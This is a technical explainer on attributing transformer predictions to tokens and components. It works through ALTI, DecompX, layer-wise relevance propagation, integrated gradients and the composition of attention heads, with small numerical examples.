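Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, accept this way of splitting the attention step but object to norms. A norm contains no information about direction, and a few unusually large dimensions can dominate it. Their method, ALTI, measures instead how close each vector comes to the total. If the vectors $z_1,\dots,z_m$ add up to $y$, the contribution of $z_j$ is

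$$c_j=\frac{p_j}{\sum_kp_k},\qquad p_j=\max\big(0,\;\lVert y\rVert_1-\lVert y-z_j\rVert_1\big).$$

Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries, which gives large dimensions less influence than squaring them would.

For example, suppose three positions supply (2, 1), (1, 2) and (0, −1), which add up to (3, 2). The total has length 5 by this measure. The vectors (2, 1) and (1, 2) are each at distance 2 from it, so each has $p_j=3$. The vector (0, −1) is at distance 6, which is more than 5, so its $p_j$ is zero. The contributions are 0.5, 0.5 and 0. ALTI then multiplies the tables of contributions across layers, as in rollout. It also leaves out the MLPs.

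### What non-negative shares leave out

The vector (0, −1) in this example did affect the total, which would have been (3, 3) without it. Projecting the vector onto the total, as Cunningham and Muça Cirone do, gives it a contribution of −0.15. ALTI cannot show this effect because it sets negative scores to zero.

Strong cancellation is harder to handle because it requires signed shares. For example, the vectors (4, 0) and (−3, 0) add up to (1, 0), and no two non-negative numbers that sum to 1 can describe their contributions. ALTI's formula fails in this extreme case because both vectors are further from the total than the total is from zero, so it divides zero by zero.

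Multiplying layers together adds another problem, since a token can contribute to the same vector by several routes and those contributions can cancel. Suppose "report" adds (2, 0) to the vector at the last position by one route and (−2, 0) by another, for a net contribution of zero. A rollout-style calculation multiplies only non-negative numbers, so it might give the routes 0.20 and 0.10 and credit "report" with 0.30. Because the shares must sum to 1, the tokens that supplied the entire vector get only 0.70.

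Even without cancellation, a single number cannot show which part of a vector came from a token. Suppose the stream at some position is (1, 1), where "report" supplied (1, 0) and "about" supplied (0, 1). If a later head reads only the first dimension, everything it moves came from "report". But rollout would give each token a share of one half, so it would divide the head's output equally between them.

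### Adding a target with ALTI-Logit

The methods so far explain a vector, not a prediction. In their 2023 paper, Ferrando and colleagues connect ALTI to the logits. Direct logit attribution gives the amount $\Delta^l_{w\leftarrow j}$ that layer $l$'s attention heads add to the logit of token $w$ from position $j$. *ALTI-Logit* divides this amount among the input tokens in proportion to their shares in the stream at position $j$ when it enters the layer:

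$$\Delta_{w\leftarrow s}=\sum_l\sum_jR^{l-1}_{js}\,\Delta^l_{w\leftarrow j}.$$

$R^{l-1}$ is ALTI's accumulated table, and $\Delta_{w\leftarrow s}$ is the total credit for input token $s$.

Ferrando and colleagues illustrate this with the prediction of "time" after "Once upon a". In one layer, the second position adds 10 to the logit of "time" and the third adds 4. The token "upon" makes up half of the stream at the second position and a quarter of the stream at the third, so it receives

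$$10\cdot\tfrac12+4\cdot\tfrac14=6\text{ logits}.$$

The remaining 8 logits from these two positions go to other tokens. We can use the same formula for a logit difference, which is how Ferrando and colleagues traced the choice of "has" over "have" back to "report".

ALTI-Logit assigns signed scores, but the signs come only from the last step. Suppose the 10 logits from the second position consist of +14 from "upon" and −4 from "Once". If ALTI attributes half of the stream at that position to each token, ALTI-Logit credits both with +5. It can identify a position that opposes the prediction, but it cannot distinguish which tokens within a position support the prediction and which oppose it.

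Tracking the mixing helped most in sentences where the decisive word was far from the verb. When GPT-2 Small had to choose between a singular and a plural noun right after "this" or "these", skipping the mixing step and crediting each position to its own token worked slightly better. In these cases the decisive word was next to the prediction, and ALTI's approximate shares may have moved some of its credit to other tokens.

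ALTI-Logit counts the MLPs' outputs at the last position separately from the token shares. Ferrando and colleagues found one MLP neuron that favours singular verbs after singular subjects. Its activation depends on a word such as "report", but ALTI-Logit credits its effect on the logits to the MLP. The token shares therefore sum to the logit only after we add the MLP terms, the direct contribution of the last token's embedding, and any biases.

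### Carrying a separate vector for every token

The information that rollout loses is available if we never reduce the vectors to single numbers. Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023), in *DecompX*, write the stream at each position as a sum with one vector for each input token:

$$x_i^l=\sum_kx^l_{i\leftarrow k}.$$

At the start, each position's vector belongs entirely to its own token. The method then sends all the parts through the model side by side. With the attention weights frozen, the part of the heads' output that belongs to token $k$ is

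$$\sum_h\sum_ja_{ij}^h\,x^l_{j\leftarrow k}W_V^hW_O^h.$$

The method adds this to the token's existing part of the stream. Each normalisation step applies the scale of the complete vector to every part. In the earlier example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) stay separate, so a head that reads only the first dimension passes on nothing from "about".

To get through an MLP, DecompX replaces the activation function with a straight line. Suppose a neuron receives a total input $z$ and has the output $g(z)$. The line runs through zero and the point $(z,g(z))$, so its slope is

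$$\theta=\frac{g(z)}{z}.$$

Multiplying each token's part of $z$ by this slope gives parts that add up exactly to $g(z)$. This is the proportional rule used earlier for the neuron that passes positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

The slope applies only to this particular input and does not describe how the neuron would respond to a change. If two tokens contribute +2 and −3 to that neuron, the total is −1, the output is zero, and both tokens get zero credit, even though the output would have been 2 without the token that supplied −3. When the total is positive but close to zero, the tokens' credits can be much larger than the output. For example, BERT's activation function turns a total of 0.1 into about 0.054. If that total is the sum of +5 and −4.9, the two tokens get credits of +2.70 and −2.65.

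Bias vectors belong to no token, so DecompX has to divide them by another rule. It gives token $k$ a fraction

$$\omega_k=\frac{|b\cdot z_k|}{\sum_m|b\cdot z_m|}$$

of the bias $b$, where $z_k$ is the token's part of the vector before the bias is added. A token gets more of the bias if its part is long and lies along the same line. This rule makes the final numbers complete, but it is hard to claim that any token caused a constant that the model adds to every input. Modarressi and colleagues found that it had only a slight effect on how well the method identified important tokens.

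At the end, DecompX passes the separate vectors through BERT's classification layers, which gives each token a signed share of the score for each class. The shares for a class add up to its score. In tests on four text-classification tasks, DecompX was better than GlobEc or ALTI at identifying the tokens that BERT relied on. A version that left out the MLPs, biases and classification layers still did better than GlobEnc, so keeping the vectors separate helped by itself.

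Modarressi and colleagues lacked the resources to test DecompX on large language models. *DePass* (2025) describes a similar forward pass for models that predict the next token. The procedure takes much more computation and memory with long prompts, because each position needs a vector for every token up to that point. A prompt of 1,000 tokens would require about 500,000 vectors in each layer instead of 1,000. DecompX's rule also does not cover the product of two vectors inside a gated MLP.

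### Keeping only the main routes

We can also look for the parts of the model that information mainly passed through, instead of giving every token a share. *Information Flow Routes* (Ferrando and Voita, 2024) represents the model as a graph. Each *node* is the residual stream at one position and depth, and each *edge* is a contribution to it, such as the output of an attention head reading from another position, the output of an MLP, or the stream carried forward from the previous step.

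They measure an edge's importance with ALTI's formula. If the edges into a node supply vectors $z_1,\dots,z_m$ that add up to $y$, the importance of edge $j$ is the $c_j$ defined above. The search starts at the top of the stream at the last position, keeps every incoming edge whose importance exceeds a threshold $\tau$, and repeats this at the nodes those edges came from. With $\tau=0.04$, it would keep a head with an importance of 0.15 and drop one with 0.03.

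This method includes the MLPs but treats each one as a single edge. Attention is split among many heads and positions, so an MLP usually looks more important than any one head. The search also starts from the final vector rather than a logit, so it finds the same routes for every candidate word.

| Method | Signed? | Depends on the target token? | Treatment of MLPs | What adds up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
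| Attention rollout | No | No | Left out | Token shares sum to 1 |
| MACS | No | No | Left out | Nothing |
| GlobEnc | No | No | Affect only a normalisation scale | Nothing, because norms hide cancellation |
| ALTI | No | No | Left out | Token shares sum to 1 |
| ALTI-Logit | Yes | Yes | Separate terms, left out of the mixing | Token shares and separate terms sum to the logit |
| DecompX | Yes | Yes | Divided among tokens | Token shares sum to the score |
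| Information Flow Routes | No | No | One edge each | Importances into a node sum to 1 before pruning |

On the sentences about Mary and John, the routes in GPT-2 Small consisted mostly of heads that Wang and colleagues had already found by patching. They also included several heads that take part in almost every prediction. These extra heads disappeared when Ferrando and Voita subtracted the results for matching sentences with three different names. Finding the routes for 50 examples took 5 seconds, while an automated search that uses patching took 8 minutes.

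Ferrando and Voita also show how much patching depends on the comparison prompt. In their example, the model completes a date range such as "from the year 1732 to the year 17" and has to choose a number above 32. Earlier researchers had replaced the original two digits with "01". This hardly changed the routes, since the model still has to choose a larger number. With "00", the heads that handle the comparison became less important.

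Information flow routes need no comparison prompt, so we can extract them for any text, but the results are less specific than those of path patching. *The Same But Different* (2024), which used both methods to compare how models process different languages, notes that the routes tend to contain more generic components and form larger circuits than path patching finds.

Ferrando and Voita used this freedom to study Llama 2 7B on ordinary web text. In many layers, the most important head mainly takes information from the previous token. Other important heads in the early layers combine the pieces of words that the tokeniser has split. Some heads were specialised by subject. The most important heads for addition were among the least important on general text, and different heads were important for code and for languages other than English.

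At the first period in a text, almost nothing that the heads or MLPs wrote mattered in most layers, and the residual stream passed through nearly unchanged. Until the last three layers, the period functioned for later tokens like the marker at the beginning of the text. This happened even when the period did not end a sentence, as in "St. Thomas".

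## How do gradients and relevance rules pass credit through nonlinear steps?

DecompX carries a separate vector for every token forward through the model, which takes a lot of computation on long prompts. If we only want to explain one logit, we can start from that logit and pass credit backwards instead. Training software computes gradients this way, so one forward and one backward pass give a score for every token and neuron. The difficulty is how to divide credit at nonlinear steps.

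### Gradient times input

Let $f$ be a logit or a logit difference, and let $x_i$ be one number in a token's embedding. *Gradient times input* gives it the score

$$R_i=x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}.$$

A token's score is the sum of the scores for its embedding's dimensions. If $f$ is linear and has no constant term, the token scores are exactly the terms that add up to its output. Otherwise, a token's score is the rate at which $f$ would change if we scaled the token's embedding up slightly. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, point out that gradient methods therefore explain the logit's derivatives and not the logit itself.

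An input's gradient can be very different from the effect of removing that input. Suppose $f(x)$ rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At $x=3$ the function is *saturated*, so the gradient gives the input a score of zero, even though setting $x$ to 0 would lower $f$ from 1 to 0. Gradients can also be noisy in deep networks. SmoothGrad is meant to reduce this noise by averaging the gradient over many copies of the input with small random changes.

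### Integrated gradients and the baseline

Integrated gradients, the method that IG-Lens applies to the residual stream, was first a way to score inputs. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) defines it along a straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the actual input $x$:

$$\text{IG}_i=(x_i-x_i')\int_0^1\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x'+t(x-x')\big)\,dt.$$

In the saturation example with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first third of the path and 0 for the rest. Its average is 1/3, and multiplying by the distance of 3 gives a score of 1. As with IG-Lens, the scores always add up to $f(x)-f(x')$, a property researchers call *completeness*.

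With a baseline of 2, the whole path would lie on the flat stretch and the input would score 0. Both scores are correct, because the value of $f$ at the input differs from $f(0)$ but equals $f(2)$. For text, the usual baseline is an embedding of zeros. No token has that embedding, and the points along the path do not correspond to real text either, so the method relies on the model's behaviour on inputs unlike its training data. Arras and colleagues object that a user who doesn't know the right answer cannot tell which baseline is best. The method also takes longer, because software approximates the integral with several backward passes; *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) used 20 steps.

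### Relevance propagation through a linear layer

*Layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP) divides credit, called *relevance*, one layer at a time. It starts with relevance equal to the logit and passes it back to the input.

Suppose a neuron $j$ computes $z_j=\sum_i x_iw_{ij}+b_j$ and has received relevance $R_j$. Its total is already a sum, so we can give each input the same fraction of $R_j$ that its term makes up of $z_j$. An input usually feeds several neurons, so we add up what it gets from each:

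$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{x_iw_{ij}}{z_j+\epsilon\,\text{sign}(z_j)}\,R_j.$$

The *stabiliser* $\epsilon$ is a small positive number that prevents division by zero.

For example, take a neuron without a bias whose inputs are 3 and 4, with weights 2 and −1. The terms are +6 and −4, and the total is 2. If the neuron has a relevance of 5, then without a stabiliser the inputs get

$$\frac{6}{2}\cdot5=15\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{-4}{2}\cdot5=-10.$$

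These add up to 5, although each is larger in magnitude than the amount being divided. With $\epsilon=0.5$, the denominator becomes 2.5 and the shares become 12 and −8, which add up to 4 because the stabiliser absorbs the other 1. The stabiliser matters most when the terms nearly cancel. If the negative term were −5.9, the shares would be 300 and −295 without a stabiliser, and about 50 and −49 with one. In practice $\epsilon$ is much smaller than 0.5, so it absorbs little unless the total is close to zero. A bias also receives a share, so the inputs' shares add up to the logit only if the model has no biases.

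The *γ-rule* also conserves relevance, but it gives extra weight to terms with the same sign as the total. With $\gamma=1$, it counts the +6 twice, which splits the 5 into 7.5 and −2.5. As $\gamma$ grows, these shares approach 5 and 0. Achtibat and colleagues use this rule for vision transformers, where the plain rule gives noisy results. They saw no such noise in language models.

### Activation functions and normalisation

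An activation function has one input and one output, so LRP passes all the relevance through. DecompX does the equivalent by replacing the function with a straight line through zero. The gradient instead uses the function's slope at the current point. The two approaches agree for a function that passes positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, but not for the smooth functions in most current models. SiLU, which Llama 2 uses, turns an input of 1 into 0.73, but its slope there is 0.93, so gradient times input gives a score of 0.93. For an input of −1, the output is −0.27 and the score is −0.07.

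Normalisation causes a much larger error. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, prove that when gradient times input goes back through LayerNorm, the total relevance shrinks by the factor

$$1-\frac{\text{Var}(x)}{\delta+\text{Var}(x)},$$

where $\delta$ is a tiny constant that LayerNorm adds to the variance. If the variance is 1 and $\delta$ is $10^{-6}$, only about a millionth of the relevance is left. This happens because doubling the whole vector leaves LayerNorm's output almost unchanged, and the sum of the gradient-times-input scores measures the effect of exactly this kind of scaling. In an image classifier that Ali and colleagues tested, the sum of the scores was almost anticorrelated with the model's output.

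Ali and colleagues treat the standard deviation as a constant, which turns LayerNorm into a linear layer. Achtibat and colleagues reach the same rule by approximating the normalisation around zero instead of the actual input. On all nine of Ali and colleagues' datasets, this change improved the results more than their change to attention did.

### Two ways to divide credit in a head

A head multiplies attention weights by value outputs, and both factors depend on the input. Gradient times input credits each factor with the entire product. If a weight is 0.75 and a value is 4, the product is 3, but each factor gets a score of 3, so the scores add up to 6.

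Ali and colleagues treat the attention weights as constants, so the values receive all the relevance and the queries and keys receive none. AttnLRP, the method of Achtibat and colleagues, gives half to each factor. If $o=\sum_i a_iv_i$ is one number in the head's output and $R_o$ is its relevance, then

$$R_{a_i}=R_{v_i}=\frac12\cdot\frac{a_iv_i}{o}\,R_o.$$

The half of the relevance that goes to the attention weights continues back through the softmax to the attention scores. Each score comes from a query and a key, so AttnLRP again splits the relevance equally between them.

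Suppose a head attends to two positions with scores of 1.10 and 0, which give weights of 0.75 and 0.25. The values at those positions are 4 and −4, so the head's output is 3 − 1 = 2, and we give it a relevance of 2.

| Relevance received by | Position 1 | Position 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values, if the weights are constants | +3.00 | −1.00 | 2.00 |
| Values, under AttnLRP | +1.50 | −0.50 | 1.00 |
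| Attention weights, under AttnLRP | +1.50 | −0.50 | 1.00 |
| Attention scores, under AttnLRP | +0.82 | 0.00 | 0.82 |

Of the 0.82 that reaches the scores, 0.41 goes to the key at position 1 and 0.41 to the query at the position where the head writes. AttnLRP can therefore credit a token for helping direct a head's attention, even if the head takes nothing from that token's value.

A gated MLP also multiplies two numbers that both depend on the input, and so does a *mixture-of-experts* layer, which weights the outputs of several MLPs. Achtibat and colleagues also apply the half-and-half rule to these products. For comparison, they extend Ali and colleagues' approach by treating the gate as a constant.

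### Why the softmax step loses relevance

For the softmax, AttnLRP uses ordinary gradient times input. The score $s_i$ of position $i$ receives

$$R_{s_i}=s_i\Big(R_{a_i}-a_i\sum_kR_{a_k}\Big).$$

In the example, position 1 gets 1.10 × (1.5 − 0.75 × 1) = 0.82. Position 2 gets nothing because its score is 0, and the remaining 0.18 goes to neither position.

When every attention score is zero, the head attends equally to all positions and can still produce a large output, but AttnLRP's softmax formula multiplies every share of relevance by zero. Achtibat and colleagues assign the missing relevance to a hidden constant, like the bias of a linear layer, since a softmax gives positive weights even when all its inputs are zero. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes AttnLRP's rules as conserving relevance, but this is true of the softmax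 only if we count the constant's share, because the shares that reach the tokens do not add up to the logit.

We can also calculate how much gets through. Let $g_i=R_{a_i}/a_i$, and let $\bar g=\sum_ka_kg_k$ be its average under the attention weights. The attention weights have a total relevance of $\bar g$, while the scores receive

$$\sum_iR_{s_i}=\sum_ia_i\,s_i\,(g_i-\bar g).$$

This is the covariance between $s_i$ and $g_i$ under the attention weights, and it need not equal $\bar g$. If all positions supply the same value, every $g_i$ equals $\bar g$ and the scores get no credit, which is sensible because where the head attended made no difference. But AttnLRP gives the values only half the credit, even though they alone determined the output.

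The attention scores also receive almost no credit when a head puts nearly all its attention on one position, because the softmax is then saturated. The half of the credit that goes to the values still passes through.

The individual shares can also change when the attention weights do not. Adding the same vector to all the keys could raise both scores in the example by 10. The attention weights would stay the same, but the scores' relevance would become +8.32 and −7.50, which still adds up to 0.82.

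Earlier versions of LRP forced the softmax to conserve relevance, either by dividing the constant's share equally among the scores or by passing each weight's relevance straight to its score. Both can give relevance to a score of zero, and the next step back then divides by that score. Achtibat and colleagues compared the methods on a question to Llama 2 7B about how high an expedition climbed on Mount Everest. Relevance values reached magnitudes of about $10^{15}$ with the rules that forced conservation, but stayed between −4 and 4 with AttnLRP and with constant attention weights.

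### The same rules as gradients of a modified model

Both sets of rules are equivalent to gradient times input on a slightly modified model. Neural network software has a *detach* operation, which leaves a number unchanged in the forward run but treats it as a constant when computing gradients. Ali and colleagues used it to implement their rules for attention and LayerNorm. Arras and colleagues proved the equivalence for the other steps and extended it to AttnLRP. In the table, square brackets mark the detached parts.

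| Step | Modified calculation | Resulting rule |
|---|---|---|
| Linear layer | No change | Shares in proportion to the terms |
| Activation function | $z\,[g(z)/z]$ | All relevance goes to the input |
| Normalisation | $(x-\text{mean})/[\text{scale}]$ | Same as a linear layer |
| Attention weight times value, weights constant | $[a]\,v$ | All relevance goes to the value |
| Attention weight times value, AttnLRP | $\tfrac12av+[\tfrac12av]$ | Half goes to each factor |
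| Softmax, AttnLRP | No change | The softmax rule above |

The proof for AttnLRP's product rule takes three lines. Let $\hat z=\tfrac12av+[\tfrac12av]$, which has the same value as $av$, and let $G=\partial f/\partial\hat z$. Then

$$\begin{aligned}R_z&=\hat z\,G=av\,G,\\ \frac{\partial f}{\partial a}&=\tfrac12v\,G,\\ R_a&=a\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial a}=\tfrac12av\,G=\tfrac12R_z.\end{aligned}$$

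The same argument with $a$ and $v$ exchanged gives $R_v=\tfrac12R_z$.

For a linear layer, the proof assumes that the stabiliser is zero. The neuron with a total of 2 and a relevance of 5 has a gradient of 5/2 = 2.5, so its first input gets 3 × 2 × 2.5 = 15, as before. This calculation never divides by the total, so it does not need a stabiliser. Arras and colleagues also found that this method ran 1.5 to 2 times as fast as an existing toolbox for AttnLRP.

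If we detach the attention weights, the normalisation scales and the slopes of the activation functions, we get the same linear model that DecompX uses. Because of the equivalence, LRP should then give each token the same share as DecompX, apart from the biases.

A backward pass also scores every neuron it goes through. Achtibat and colleagues used AttnLRP on Phi-1.5, a small language model, to find the neurons behind its prediction of "Arctic" after "The ice bear lives in the". One neuron in layer 17 stood out, and the texts that activated it most were about cold temperatures. When the researchers switched it off and strongly activated a neuron associated with sweets, the model placed the bears in a candy store. The experiment confirms that the neurons can affect the answer, but it changed both at once, so it does not measure how much the cold neuron contributed.

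### What could justify one split over another?

Many different ways of splitting the credit satisfy conservation, so it gives no basis for choosing between these rules. Chen and colleagues object that different LRP rules give different scores, and that there is no way to say what a score means or which rule is better.

*Implementation invariance* is a proposed requirement that an attribution method give the same input scores for any two networks that compute the same function. You et al. show that AttnLRP's product rule, which splits credit equally between two factors, violates it. Suppose a network computes 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If it multiplies 2 by 3 first, the rule gives the inputs 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies 3 by 4 first, they get 12, 6 and 6. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives each input 8 in both cases.

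You et al. also trained a small image classifier with attention but no softmax, so they could multiply queries, keys and values in either order without changing the output. AttnLRP's scores for the two versions had a correlation of only 0.79. Integrated gradients gave identical scores for both, but these had a correlation of −0.37 with the effect of removing each pixel. A method can therefore give the same scores for equivalent computations without those scores matching causal effects.

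The requirement also makes sense only when we attribute predictions to inputs. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) defends it by arguing that scores might otherwise reflect a network's architecture. But when we attribute a prediction to heads or neurons, the architecture is part of what we want to explain, and another network that computes the same function may have no corresponding heads. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that, even for inputs, several sets of requirements single out integrated gradients only after we fix the type of method and the path.

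Achtibat and colleagues justify the equal split with *Shapley values*. An input's Shapley value is the average change in the output when we switch that input from its baseline to its actual value, over every order of switching the inputs. With baselines of zero, a product stays at zero until we switch the last factor. Each factor is last equally often, so the factors share the product equally.

But the equal split compares the head with one whose attention weights are all zero, which is impossible because softmax makes them sum to 1. Other baselines give different splits. In the example, position 1 has a weight of 0.75 and a value of 4, so their product is 3. Suppose the baseline is equal attention to both positions, so that the weight starts at 0.5 and the value at 0. Changing the weight to 0.75 adds 0 if the value is still 0 and 1 if it is already 4. The weight gets the average, 0.5, and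 the value gets the remaining 2.5. If the baseline keeps the weight at 0.75, the weight gets 0 and the value gets 3, which is Ali and colleagues' rule. Treating the weights as constants in this way measures what the head moved, given where it attended. Choosing between the rules therefore means choosing what to compare the head's attention with.

Experiments do not settle the choice either. On short film-review sentences, You et al. found that a BERT classifier's token scores correlated with the effect of removing each token at 0.52 when attention weights were treated as constants and at 0.22 with AttnLRP. On longer reviews, the two were almost equal. Treating the weights as constants helped most in the middle and later layers. Achtibat et al. found AttnLRP better at identifying important tokens in larger models. In tests by Arras et al., the better method depended on the model family.

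### Gradient methods built for decoder models

Some newer methods combine several signals of a token's importance instead of dividing the logit exactly. Pramanik, Maliha and colleagues (2026) argue in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* that linear approximations miss much of what happens when a decoder-only model generates text. Their method combines a measure of how tokens influence one another across layers, a measure of curvature, and the change in the model's predictions when a token is masked.

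The curvature comes from the *Hessian*, the table of a function's second derivatives, which shows how the gradient changes as the inputs change. At the bottom of a valley, the gradient is zero even though a step in either direction raises the function, and the Hessian captures this upward curve. On a flat stretch, as in the saturation example, the Hessian is zero too. Masking a token can still reveal its effect there, because masking changes the input by a large amount instead of a tiny one.

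HETA uses the *KL divergence*, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, to measure the effect of masking a token. The KL divergence is never negative, so this part of HETA shows how much a token mattered but not whether it supported the predicted word. Pramanik and colleagues acknowledge that HETA takes more time and memory than simpler methods and is less efficient on long texts.

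Grad-ELLM, which Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, introduce alongside a critique of existing accuracy tests, stays closer to the head equation. For each layer, it computes the gradient $w$ of the next token's logit with respect to the attention output at the current position. It then gives position $i$ the score

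$$H_i=\max\big(0,\;\lambda_i\,(w\cdot v_i)\big),$$

where $v_i$ is the position's value vector and $\lambda_i$ is a modified attention weight. The method adds up these scores over a chosen set of layers.

Direct logit attribution would project the value output onto the logit's fixed direction. Grad-ELLM uses the gradient instead, so it includes an estimate of how later layers respond to the attention layer's output. But it does not trace credit from a position back to the tokens that supplied its content, and taking the maximum with zero removes any evidence against the prediction.

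The modified weights also differ from the ones the model used. Huang and Chan consider softmax weights too concentrated on a few tokens, so they rescale the attention scores linearly to run from 0 to 1. For example, three tokens with softmax weights of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 would get modified weights of 1, 0.49 and 0. The second token now counts about half as much as the first instead of a tenth as much, so a Grad-ELLM score is not a share of the head's output.

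## How do heads build on one another, and what does freezing attention leave out?

Methods that treat attention weights as constants add up what each input token contributes to the logit along every path through the heads. Elhage and colleagues separate these paths. Their *path expansion* multiplies out the layers of a transformer without MLPs, which turns the logits into a sum with one term for each path from input to output. The expansion shows how heads combine and which combinations we lose when we freeze attention.

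### Multiplying out the layers

Let $X$ be the matrix whose rows are the embeddings at each position. A head with attention pattern $A^h$ and OV circuit matrix $W^h=W_V^hW_O^h$ outputs $A^hXW^h$ across all positions. Multiplying by $A^h$ mixes vectors from different positions, and multiplying by $W^h$ transforms the vector at each position.

In a two-layer model, first-layer heads read $X$, and second-layer heads read $X$ plus everything the first layer wrote. If we leave out normalisation and biases, substitute the first layer into the second, and multiply by the unembedding matrix $U$, the logits are

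$$XU+\sum_hA^hXW^hU+\sum_{h_1,h_2}A^{h_2}A^{h_1}XW^{h_1}W^{h_2}U.$$

The first sum runs over the heads of both layers, and the second over every pair of a first-layer and a second-layer head.

The term $XU$ is the *direct path*, which depends only on the current token and can, for example, help predict "Obama" after "Barack". Each term in the first sum is a path through one head, which can draw on one earlier token at a time. What such a head writes for a given source token doesn't depend on the destination token, which limits what the model can learn. Suppose a single head attends to "keep" from both "in" and "at", and raises the logits of "mind" to complete "keep in mind" and "bay" to complete "keep at bay". It must then also raise the logits for the mistaken continuations "keep in bay" and "keep at mind". Elhage and colleagues often found errors of this kind in one-layer models.

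With 12 heads in each layer, the two-layer model has 1 direct path, 24 paths through one head and 144 through two. Each further layer multiplies the number of paths by 13, so GPT-2 Small, with 12 such layers, would have about 23 trillion even without its MLPs. That is too many to list, so methods such as DecompX add the paths together as they go.

In a model with normalisation, each path is also divided by the scales of the normalisation steps along it. Paths through different layers pass through different steps, so Elhage and colleagues warn that the paths' sizes are hard to compare.

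### Composition through values, keys and queries

A head reads the residual stream through three matrices, so it can use an earlier head's output in three ways. In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) studied one example of each in GPT-2 Small.

| Kind | Where the later head uses the earlier output | What this changes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-composition | In its values | What the head moves | A duplicate token head (3.0) and an S-inhibition head (7.9) |
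| K-composition | In its keys | Which positions attract its attention | A previous-token head and an induction head |
| Q-composition | In its queries | What the current position matches | An S-inhibition head (7.9) and a name mover (9.9) |

Only V-composition appears as a separate term in the expansion of the logits. A term with two heads has the same form as a term with one, with attention pattern $A^{h_2}A^{h_1}$ and matrix $W^{h_1}W^{h_2}$. Elhage and colleagues call such a pair of heads a *virtual attention head*. They write the matrix as $W^{h_2}W^{h_1}$ because they multiply vectors from the other side.

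For example, if two heads each give the previous token a weight of 0.8, their virtual head gives the token two places back a weight of at least 0.64. Elhage and colleagues often see heads that attend to the previous token but not heads that attend two tokens back, and they suggest this may be because virtual heads already attend that far back.

Attention rollout, by contrast, ignores the heads' matrices. If the second head's values don't use anything the first head wrote, then $W^{h_1}W^{h_2}$ is zero and so is the virtual head's contribution, but rollout would still credit this route.

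K- and Q-composition change the attention pattern itself. Let $e_i$ be the embedding at position $i$, let $r_i$ be what the first-layer heads wrote there, and let $M=W_QW_K^\top/\sqrt{d_k}$ for a second-layer head. Its attention score is

$$s_{ij}=e_iMe_j^\top+r_iMe_j^\top+e_iMr_j^\top+r_iMr_j^\top.$$

The second term comes from Q-composition, the third from K-composition and the fourth from both together. The terms add up to the attention score, but a softmax then normalizes that score against the scores at other positions. The head's output therefore has no separate part that comes from the third term, and we can't describe the two heads as a single virtual head.

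### Do virtual heads matter?

Elhage and colleagues measured how much virtual heads helped a two-layer model without MLPs predict text. A virtual head's output is never a separate vector inside the model, so they could not set it to zero. They recorded the attention patterns from a normal run, then ran the model three more times with those patterns fixed. In each of those three runs, they saved every head's output and controlled what the head added to the residual stream.

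| Run with fixed patterns | What each head adds to the stream | Paths that reach the logits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | The direct path |
| 2 | The output saved in run 1 | The direct path and single heads |
| 3 | The output saved in run 2 | All paths |

In run 1, every head reads only the embeddings, so its saved output contains nothing from other heads. The improvement in prediction from run 1 to run 2 therefore measures what the single heads contribute, and the improvement from run 2 to run 3 measures what the virtual heads add.

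The virtual heads made little difference, even combined. Among the single heads, those in the second layer mattered most. However, the attention patterns were fixed from the normal run, so they already included all the effects of K- and Q-composition. The experiment therefore shows that this model gained little from V-composition, but it doesn't show that the heads worked independently.

Virtual heads may matter more in larger models, which have many more of them. In GPT-2 Small, the S-inhibition heads rely on V-composition for information about which name is repeated. *Benchmarking and Understanding Compositional Relational Reasoning of LLMs* (2024) studies much larger models, including Vicuna-33B, and describes heads that V-compose to form critical paths in its reasoning tasks.

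### Measuring composition from the weights

To find out which heads could be working together, we can compare their matrices without running the model. Elhage and colleagues define a *composition score* for an earlier head $h_1$ and a later head $h_2$:

$$\frac{\lVert W^{h_1}M\rVert_F}{\lVert W^{h_1}\rVert_F\,\lVert M\rVert_F}.$$

$M$ is the later head's $W_VW_O$ for V-composition, $W_QW_K^\top$ for Q-composition, and $W_KW_Q^\top$ for K-composition. The *Frobenius norm* $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score is zero if $M$ maps every direction in which the earlier head writes to zero, and it can't exceed 1.

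Even unrelated matrices overlap a little. If their directions are random, the score is typically about $1/\sqrt d$ for a residual stream with $d$ dimensions, or 0.036 when $d$ is 768. Elhage and colleagues therefore subtract the average score of random matrices with the same shapes.

Their original figure for the two-layer model showed significant K-composition between one first-layer head and several second-layer heads, and no significant V- or Q-composition. They later published a correction, because their software had changed the order of the matrices to save time. Moving the last matrix in a product to the front doesn't change the product's trace or its nonzero eigenvalues, but it can change the Frobenius norm. For example, if

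$$P=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}\quad\text{and}\quad Q=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},$$

then $PQ$ is zero, while $QP$ has a norm of 1. In the corrected figure, the main K-composition remains, but more heads are connected. Two of the second-layer heads also use the output of a head that attends to the last several tokens. The error affected only this figure, so it does not change the result of the virtual-head experiment.

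The composition score works less well in larger models. Merullo and colleagues found that pairs of heads known to interact in GPT-2 Small did not reliably score higher than random pairs. They got a clearer signal by using *singular value decomposition* to split each head's matrix into 64 simple parts, each reading one direction and writing one. When paired with name mover 9.9, one part of S-inhibition head 8.6 scored five standard deviations above the average for that head's parts.

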